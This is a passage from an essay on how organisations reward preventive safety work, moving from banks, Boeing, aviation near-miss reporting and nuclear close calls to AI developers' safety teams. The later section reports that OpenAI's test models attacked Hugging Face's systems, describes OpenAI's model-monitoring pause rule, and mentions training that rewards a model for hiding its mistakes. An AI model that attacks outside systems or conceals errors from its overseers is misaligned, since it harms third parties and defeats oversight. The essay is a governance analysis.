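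An organisation can also give the head of its safety function more pay and authority. Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether this works, because they publish details of their senior officers' positions and pay, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested many of them at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies. They built a yearly index of each company's risk management from six facts. Four were whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

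The pay comparison often relied on an estimate. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was in that group in only about a fifth of the yearly records. For the remaining records, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where they could.

They measured danger by "tail risk", a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis, a smaller share of bad loans, and better profits and share returns. An index score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Between 1995 and 2010, a similar difference was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the comparison.

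In ordinary years, however, banks with stronger risk management did not earn better returns for their shareholders, although they tended to be more profitable. A risk officer asking for more authority in 2005 therefore could not have used the share price to support the request.

These results could mean that influential risk officers restrained traders. But a cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and treat its risk officer well, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Banks with high tail risk during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which gives the second explanation some support.

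Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the explanations in two ways. First, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting culture of caution. Tail risk was still lower after years with a higher index. But a bank's leaders could have become more cautious and then both raised the index and reduced tail risk. To address this, they predicted each bank's later index from the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, which should not reflect a change in the bank's own caution. The relationship with tail risk remained.

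That second test works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection with this bank's later risk. This is open to doubt because banks of similar size often face the same regulators and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli believe both explanations matter and are very hard to separate. Their evidence makes it likely that strong risk management does some good, but not that it accounts for the whole difference between banks.

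The case for raising the risk officer's pay alone is weaker. In separate analyses of relative pay and board oversight, higher relative pay before the crisis went with better profits during it, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with better oversight by the board's risk committee. In comparisons of each bank with itself over the whole period, neither measure on its own had a statistically significant relationship with tail risk. High pay may partly reflect authority that a risk officer already has, in which case a raise would not create it.

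### Microsoft and Boeing since 2024

Two large American companies changed their pay schemes in 2024 after damaging failures. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in spring 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then made security part of every employee's performance review and tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of these executives' bonuses.

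Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards. As at Transocean, the cut was a large share of the bonus but small compared with total pay.

For ordinary employees, the review may matter more than the money, because an engineer can use it to describe a flaw she found before anyone exploited it. Employees could also fill the review with lists of completed training courses, especially in jobs that have little to do with security.

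It is hard to tell what the scheme has achieved. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. One attack doesn't show that the scheme failed, because the scheme could not quickly remove flaws from years of existing software. Microsoft has reported security improvements, but they can't be credited to pay alone, because the company also assigned thousands of engineers to security work.

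Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined 75% of the annual bonus for non-union staff. In the division that builds airliners, Boeing then based 60% of the bonus on safety and quality. This was a much larger change than adding a small safety bonus to pay based mostly on financial targets. The new bonus also covered quality problems that occur often enough to measure, such as work that staff have to redo.

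Boeing has made some progress since then. After the accident, American regulators limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and in October 2025 they allowed Boeing to raise it to 42. But the bonus formula may have contributed little to this progress, because Boeing had also slowed its production lines and expanded training, and regulators had increased their inspections.

In 2025 Boeing began basing bonuses on a single company-wide score instead of a separate score for each division. This may encourage divisions to help one another, but a team that improves quality in one factory will barely affect a score shared by more than 100,000 people. The change also makes it harder to learn whether the bonuses work, because Boeing can no longer compare divisions that reward safety and quality differently.

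## Near-miss reports and drills as evidence of preventive work

To reward preventive work, an organisation needs evidence of it before a disaster happens. It can get this evidence by running drills or asking staff to report near misses. Both are far more frequent than disasters, so they can show within a few years what an accident-free record would take about 254 years to show.

### Ten planted faults

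Suppose a director has two similar units, one careful and one careless, and doesn't know which is which. An inspector secretly plants faults in both, such as a wrong gauge reading or a mislabelled valve. The careful unit catches 90% of the faults and the careless one 60%.

Each fault that a unit catches multiplies the odds that it is the careful one by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each fault it misses multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the director starts with even odds and the unit catches k of n faults, then

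odds = 1.5ᵏ × 0.25ⁿ⁻ᵏ

On average the careful unit will catch nine faults out of ten, which gives odds of 9.6 to 1.

| Faults caught out of ten | Odds | Chance of this score if careful | Chance of this score if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 to 1 for "careful" | 35% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 9.6 to 1 for "careful" | 39% | 4% |
| 8 | 1.6 to 1 for "careful" | 19% | 12% |
| 7 | 3.7 to 1 for "careless" | 6% | 21% |
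| 6 | 22 to 1 for "careless" | 1% | 25% |

With only ten drills, the careful unit can still do badly by chance. It has a 26% chance of catching eight or fewer faults, and one extra miss divides the odds that it is careful by six. If it catches 18 of twenty faults, those odds rise to about 92 to 1.

The calculation works only if the faults come as a surprise. If the inspector announces each drill, everyone will be alert that day, and the careful unit might catch 98% and the careless one 95%. The director would then need about 190 drills to expect odds of 10 to 1. The faults also need to vary. If the inspector plants the same one ten times and staff remember it, the last nine drills add almost no evidence to the first.

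Drill scores become less reliable when careers depend on them, because people will look for ways to get a good one. Suppose one careless unit in ten obtains the list of faults in advance and catches them all. A careful unit would then be only 3.3 times as likely as a careless one to get a perfect score, instead of 58 times. It would be almost 11 times as likely to score nine, so a slightly imperfect score would be better evidence of care than a perfect one. The Air Force treated perfect scores as the better evidence in its monthly tests at Malmstrom.

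Examiners can also adjust their standards. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe how the US Navy cut an aircraft carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, but the referees had changed their evaluation to compensate, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

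Even a drill run honestly tests only the faults its planners thought to include. At Davis-Besse, for example, a control-room crew could have handled every simulated emergency perfectly while acid corroded the reactor's lid.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Someone has to report a near miss before it can serve as evidence, and the person who knows most about it is often the person who made the mistake. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

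The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect near-miss reports. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust an agency that could also punish them. It therefore paid NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report. Two analysts, who may be former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They can telephone the reporter for details and alert an airport or the FAA to a hazard, but they can't order anyone to fix it. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes anything else that could identify the reporter and destroys the original.

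Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within ten days.

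The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports received in February 2026, and mechanics sent 3%.

These numbers show that people are willing to use the system, but they are a poor measure of safety. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported NASA's view that the surge in 2023 was a good sign, and compared that year with 2020. But the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet in 2020, and NASA's totals show slightly fewer reports in 2023 (106,087) than in 2019 (107,879). A newspaper analysis quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog found that one class of near miss in the database had more than doubled in a decade, but the analysis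 did not establish whether flying had become more dangerous or people had become more willing to report.

Protecting people who report incidents affects what they report. A pilot has most reason to file a report when she has broken a rule and thinks somebody noticed. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* warns of this bias, and half of the 50 drone reports it discusses concerned breaches of regulations.

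A more basic limitation for anyone deciding promotions is that NASA's reporting system removes reporters' names, which protects them from blame but also keeps them from getting credit. A mechanic whose report prevents a crash has a date-stamped slip proving that he sent a report, but his employer may never learn what he reported. NASA can't tell him that he prevented a crash because, as it acknowledges, nobody can know which accidents the system prevented.

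### The sailor who lost a wrench

An organisation that wants to praise people for reporting has to know who they are. The usual example is a sailor on the American aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, and the earliest traceable version of his story is in a University of California working paper, *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988). In this account, the seaman told the air boss, the officer in charge of flight operations, that he had lost a wrench on deck while a dozen or so aircraft were in the air. A jet engine could have sucked in the wrench and exploded, so the air boss stopped all landings, sent the aircraft to bases on land and had hundreds of people search the deck. They found the wrench, and the next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the seaman.

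Landau and Chisholm give no name, date or source for the story of the lost tool. They may have heard it from Rochlin and La Porte, who were based at Berkeley, where Landau also worked. Rochlin and La Porte's team had followed *Carl Vinson* at sea. The team's 1987 article doesn't mention a lost tool, but it makes the story plausible. It says that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may suspend flight operations, that nobody will penalise him if he is wrong, and that superiors often congratulate him publicly if he is right. Psych Safety notes that Karl Weick and two colleagues retold the story in 1999, alongside one about an engineer who received champagne for owning up to a costly error.

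Even if every detail is true, one ceremony doesn't show how often sailors report lost tools. Somebody would have to compare the reports with regular toolbox counts to find that out. The air boss's response may have mattered more than the commendation. He diverted a dozen aircraft on a junior sailor's word, and everyone on deck could see how seriously he took the report.

### When the number of reports becomes a target

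Praise for individual reports can easily turn into a target for the number of reports. Suppose one unit has 20 near misses in a year and reports 90% of them, while another has 60 and reports 30%. Both send in 18 reports. A board that compared only the totals would rate the two units equally, although the second has three times as many near misses and leaves most of them unreported.

Organisations disagree about whether they want the number of safety reports to rise or fall. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats a drop as a warning. The US military's transport and tanker crews filed 688 voluntary safety reports in the 2024 financial year and were heading for about 543 in 2025, a fall of 21%. Charter operators also filed fewer reports in 2025, but the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls the decline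 encouraging, while promising to check that "Reporting Fatigue" is not the cause. Either interpretation could be right, and the totals alone are not enough to tell.

A target for the number of near-miss reports rewards the wrong behaviour, whether managers want more reports or fewer. Staff will keep quiet if managers want fewer, as they do when bonuses depend on low injury rates, and the easiest way to meet a target for more is to report trivial hazards. Demich, Haas and McGuire, in *The use of workers' near-miss reports to improve organizational management*, say that most companies require near-miss reports, though it is unclear what the reports achieve. For three months, they studied every site of a company that produces aggregates, such as gravel. Workers recorded 249 near misses, but only 167 of these were valid near misses that had happened at work, according to *Learning from Workers'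 Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management*. The researchers rated 26% of the valid ones as critical and 19% as low risk. Nothing suggests that a quota produced the other 82 reports, but a manager paid according to the total would have had no reason to remove them.

A better measure would be the share of known events that a unit reports. An airline, for example, could use flight recorders to count unstable landing approaches, then check how many of them the crews reported. Where no recorder exists, an organisation can plant faults and count how many are reported. To judge whether a manager has done preventive work, a board could also ask whether they fixed the problem described in a serious report, for example by repairing a valve, or only forwarded the form.

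Little direct evidence shows which of these methods works best. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a study for the US Department of Defense, compared the data that different systems collect and consulted six experts from the armed services and 13 outside experts from fields such as health care, retail and construction. This is a reasonable way to gather good ideas, but it doesn't test whether they prevent accidents.

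### What NASA's leaders emphasised

People can't report a near miss if they think of it as a success. Dillon and Tinsley had already found that evaluators rate a manager who avoided failure by luck much like a successful one. They then worked with Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers, chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard centre, to look for ways to correct this. Their paper, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, uses NASA's records of anomalies on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010.

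NASA staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the organisation put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and also when more was at stake in the project. Reporting rose further when both conditions held. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

A rise in reports could also have other causes. NASA's leaders might have talked more about safety in years when spacecraft were having more trouble, or just after an accident, when everybody was more watchful anyway. Laboratory experiments help with this problem because the researchers decide which message participants receive. Emphasising either safety or the project's importance made participants more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. However, reading a message in a laboratory is easier than reporting a fault that could delay a launch.

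BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that *Columbia* flew during a period of low near-miss reporting. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without destroying it. Madsen said that employees are very good at noticing what managers really value, so leaders have to act on what they say.

Landau and Chisholm tell a story from the Vietnam War that shows how little a leader has to say to discourage bad news. After the *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had seized the radio station in Hue, Secretary of State Dean Rusk telephoned the American consul there, who denied it. The consul later admitted to the journalist Tom Wicker that the report was true. He could tell from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be true.

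Emphasising safety may not help with near misses that look harmless. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also studied American airlines, and suggested that events people consider benign might be "slipping through the cracks" (Newswise). They advised airlines to watch for the normalisation of deviance, the process by which NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

### Carriers and control rooms

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether an organisation can keep people reporting their own mistakes for decades. Those who study high-reliability organisations, including Rochlin, La Porte, Roberts and Weick, are optimistic. Scott Sagan, in a summary of their view quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), stresses that they don't expect people to be perfectly rational. They think a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses.

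Their best evidence comes from carrier decks. An aircraft lands by catching a cable, and for each landing, crews have to set four engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed. If they set them too low, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and speak up if one sounds wrong. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on USS *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

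The crew doesn't record a setting error that somebody corrects in time, so the sailor who caught it gets no written credit, though his chief probably heard him catch it. One chief told Rochlin and colleagues that the sailors who "get it" become petty officers. At this level the Navy promotes people for skill that their superiors see every day, so it doesn't need a written record.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this. The researchers picked organisations that seemed to succeed and didn't compare them with similar ones that failed. If other navies had the same habits and worse records, this method would not have revealed it. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the original cases as subunits of larger organisations, so a well-run flight deck is weak evidence about the admirals who decide how long a crew may train.

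Rochlin and colleagues found that a deckhand could stop flights without asking anyone, but that the Navy as a whole was "visibly reluctant" to admit that a ship wasn't ready until the situation was already serious. Declaring a ship unready has larger consequences than stopping flights for an afternoon, because it can lead to a missed deployment and perhaps end the captain's career.

More recent events also suggest that carrier groups haven't solved the problem. During USS *Harry S. Truman*'s deployment in 2024 and 2025, its escort *Gettysburg* shot down one of the carrier's own jets. Navy investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had failed to recognise concerns or speak up about them, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*. This happened in the escort's combat centre, not on the flight deck, which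 again suggests that good habits in one part of a force don't automatically spread to the rest.

### Sagan and the nuclear command

Sagan, a political scientist, reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls in the American nuclear forces. He considered these forces a hard test for pessimists because they had money, discipline, layers of backup and strong reasons to avoid an accident. According to lecture slides from the Brazilian university UNESP, he first thought that a serious nuclear accident was unlikely and that backup systems gave adequate protection, but he changed his mind.

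Two near misses occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A drill had helped to cause this false report, because somebody was running a training tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

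Sagan argued that the armed forces learned less from such events than they should have, because a full report would often have embarrassed the people who knew what had happened. Some left out or disguised their mistakes, and secrecy kept other units from hearing about them. He also saw a "dark side" to military discipline, because the loyalty that makes a unit obey its rules can also make its members protect one another from outsiders. Decades after Sagan's cases, some officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about the cheating there.

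Sagan's evidence has the opposite selection problem. He searched archives for things that had gone wrong, so he can't say how often the same procedures worked. The false alarms in 1962 also ended without a war because somebody intervened or checked. A defender of backup systems could count that as success. But Sagan could find only what people had written down and the government had released. Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, later obtained 245 pages describing nuclear-weapon incidents from the decade to 1967. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list looked for one of these incidents in Sagan's book and could not find it (*USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*).

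La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of his group's work. He said the group had studied how some organisations achieve very good safety records and had not claimed that good design makes failure impossible. This is fair, but it does not answer Sagan's main objection. If an organisation conceals its near misses, its record will look very good, and a researcher who chooses cases by their records may choose that organisation.

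Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think the two sides have misunderstood each other, partly because neither distinguished reliability from safety. The pilots at Volk Field reliably ran to their aircraft when they heard the alarm, as they had practised, which made the faulty wiring dangerous. An organisation that promotes people for following procedures without error may therefore become more reliable without becoming safer.

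Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different work each side studied. A carrier's crew may make up to a thousand engine settings in a day, and a sailor would have to hide a mistake from everyone listening. A nuclear unit's most dangerous errors were rare and secret, so they were easier to hide and the benefit of reporting them was less obvious. Most organisations that fear a rare disaster do both kinds of work. They can probably sustain honest reporting about everyday equipment such as pumps and wrenches, but Sagan's evidence is the better guide to whether senior people will report failures that could end their careers.

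Success can weaken reporting too. In Landau and Chisholm's account, NASA's leaders in the 1960s received a great deal of both good and bad news, and a unit outside the chain of command reviewed every critical decision. Within about a decade of the moon landing, with many of the same centres still involved, the shuttle's managers kept problems quiet to avoid political attention. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of high-reliability ideas, acknowledges that constant worry about failure is "not an easy state to sustain".

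The oil terminal at Valdez, Alaska, had an emergency team on duty around the clock until 1981, when those in charge decided that a "diminishing risk" no longer justified the cost. State officials and residents objected only briefly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Set Aside That Optimism If We Want to Avoid Disaster*. The written plan, which stayed in place, relied on volunteers and private boats for much of any clean-up. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground nearby in 1989. One unannounced drill in those eight years could have shown how few people and boats would turn up.

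## How AI developers staff, rank and reward safety work

AI developers also decide whom to hire, promote and listen to, but outsiders can see much less of how they do this than of how NASA or the US Navy does. No outside investigation appears to have published an AI developer's safety staffing and reporting lines, as the Rogers Commission did for NASA. Most of the available evidence is about OpenAI.

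### What is public

None of the five best-known Western developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) appears to have published its criteria for promoting safety staff. They also do not seem to disclose how often safety staff are promoted compared with colleagues who build products, or whether anyone's bonus depends on release dates.

California requires all but the smallest employers to state a pay range in job advertisements, so anyone can look up what a developer in San Francisco offers a new safety researcher. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. But a starting salary doesn't show what someone has to do to be promoted. Job titles don't help much either, because several developers call both junior and senior researchers "member of technical staff".

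Former employees provide some of the missing information. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, some with public statements, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Such letters explain why someone left, but seldom how managers had rated their work. They are also a skewed sample, because safety researchers who have just been promoted have no reason to write one.

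The public evidence on Meta is older and mostly concerns social media. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recalls that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". It also cites Frances Haugen, a former employee, who testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Neither example shows how Meta now treats the people who test its AI models. No comparable account of safety careers at Google DeepMind seems to exist.

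### Four safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has set up several safety teams since 2023 and broken up most of them.

| Team | Its task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | Disbanded in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI as capable as people | Split up in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of making such AI benefit everyone | Disbanded in early 2026 |
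| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Disputed since August 2026 |

When OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research in the team's field. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so it matters to them much as a budget does. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

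Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month before Leike, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI were still at OpenAI by August. He thought people were "individually giving up". This is one former employee's count, and it is hard to say how unusual the loss was without turnover figures for OpenAI's other teams.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team broke up when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, and the others joined various teams (ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*). OpenAI also transferred the seven employees of its Mission Alignment team. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left the company by August 2026.

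Preparedness lasted longer but changed leaders repeatedly. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down about eight months later and announced that he was now "an intern" on a team working on health care. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that several teams now shared the preparedness work. A committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over governance, and its leaders served one-year terms. Dylan Scandinaro later became head of Preparedness but no longer held the post by August 2026.

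Someone who leads a safety team for eight months will rarely see the results of their decisions, and their employer can't use those results to judge them. The director of the US Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, normally stays for eight years.

OpenAI's reorganisations make safety research harder to reward, because a researcher's immediate manager usually knows best what she prevented, and that manager may have gone by her next appraisal. The reorganisations don't show that OpenAI did less safety research, since it moved most of the people in these teams to other work.

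### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biological risks and hacking. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated this account and then added a company spokesperson's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

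Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its original report and said it understood that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin updated hers.

As Constantin points out, neither side disputes that separate senior people are responsible for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams, so the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than the word "disbanded" implies.

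The label matters less than who can stop a release. To show whether preparedness staff lost influence, OpenAI would have to say who had the authority before July to declare a model too dangerous to release, who has it now, and who can overrule that decision. OpenAI did not address this in its reply to the press.

### Inside research or apart from it

OpenAI also did not say in its reply who Jain reports to. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that the company was merging safety with research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left. If the head of safety reports to an executive who also has to deliver new models, OpenAI's safety function lacks an independent reporting line.

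Putting safety staff inside research teams has several advantages. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can change it while it is still unfinished. For example, she might notice that the training rewards the model for hiding its mistakes, and correct the reward the same day. Her colleagues also see her do the work, which helps them appraise it later. A separate team that first sees the model two weeks before its release can do little except ask for a delay. Separate teams can also become isolated. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public promise of resources, but still ran short of computing power.

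The main argument against embedding safety researchers is that the manager who appraises them also has a release date to meet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that safety staff should report to people insulated from release schedules and have the power to halt a release. It cites NASA before the *Challenger* disaster as a warning.

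Splitting the work by subject can also leave combined risks unnoticed. Constantin writes that no single team at OpenAI now "holds the whole picture". If a new model is somewhat better at both hacking and improving itself, the specialist in each subject might reasonably pass it, even though a model that could break into computers and use them to improve itself would deserve more concern. Jain could combine the two findings, but only if she has enough time and staff to look for such connections.

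Putting safety staff in a separate group does not guarantee their independence either. The independent engineering group at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant came to share the production managers' priorities. A developer could get much of the benefit of both arrangements by having safety staff work in research teams while someone without a release deadline decides their pay and promotion. It is not public whether any of the five developers does this.

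### More money, less security

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Over the following months, OpenAI put more resources into safety work, but the people doing that work had reason to feel less secure.

The added resources were substantial. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had also extended the automatic monitoring of its models, which added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to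 investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Safety staff also gained some formal power. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of NASA's practice during *Columbia*'s last flight. OpenAI was also moving safety experiments into its new secure computing environments first, while much other work waited.

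The rule will change behaviour only if people trust, as deckhands on American aircraft carriers do, that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. OpenAI has not said what happens to an engineer who halts an expensive training run unnecessarily, or how often anyone has done so.

It is also unclear how much of this the attack caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a statement, OpenAI gave two reasons for urgency: the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also cites both. OpenAI announced the merger of safety with research before disclosing the attack, so the merger can't have been a response to the public reaction.

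Several senior safety people left that summer, including Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI's second-in-command, former chief operating officer and chief revenue officer left at about the same time. One source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) said the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. The departures therefore don't show that OpenAI singled out safety staff.

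### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access.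 OpenAI responded that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

Balesni said that in his exit call, OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a joint letter, the three said they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and top executives. They also denied being the source of a press report about how hard Astra was to monitor (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

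OpenAI's research leaders answered that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details. They said the company never dismisses anyone for raising concerns and is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, and it had tolerated public criticism from these employees before. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. But an employer that did want to punish critics would be unlikely to admit it, and a vague charge of mishandling information would be a convenient pretext.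 Stanislav Petrov suspected that the charge over his logbook was a pretext too.

Whoever is right, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations with outside evaluators might get them fired, so their safest course is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules, with examples, on what staff may share with evaluators.

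The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced that it had appointed METR as one of its outside assessors.

### Six weeks without an incident

OpenAI slowed its training after an attack by its own models. Anthropic took a similar step, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. On 30 November 2026 he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said smaller-scale research would continue.

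In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about ten hours per week of delay. The figure is probably so low in part because smaller-scale research would continue.

Postponing dangerous capabilities is only one possible benefit of the delay. Judged only by the number of days gained, anyone at Anthropic who argued for it achieved almost nothing. But Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, and the number of days gained does not show whether Anthropic will have either when training starts. If engineers use the six weeks to fix a vulnerability that would have let a thief copy the finished model, the delay may be well worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the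 same day as before.

Anthropic could judge the staff involved by recording in November which weaknesses they intended to fix and having someone else check in January how many they had fixed. The results would show whether staff had used the six weeks for useful preparation, though they would not prove that the delay prevented a disaster. Those who did the work could also show the results to a promotion panel.

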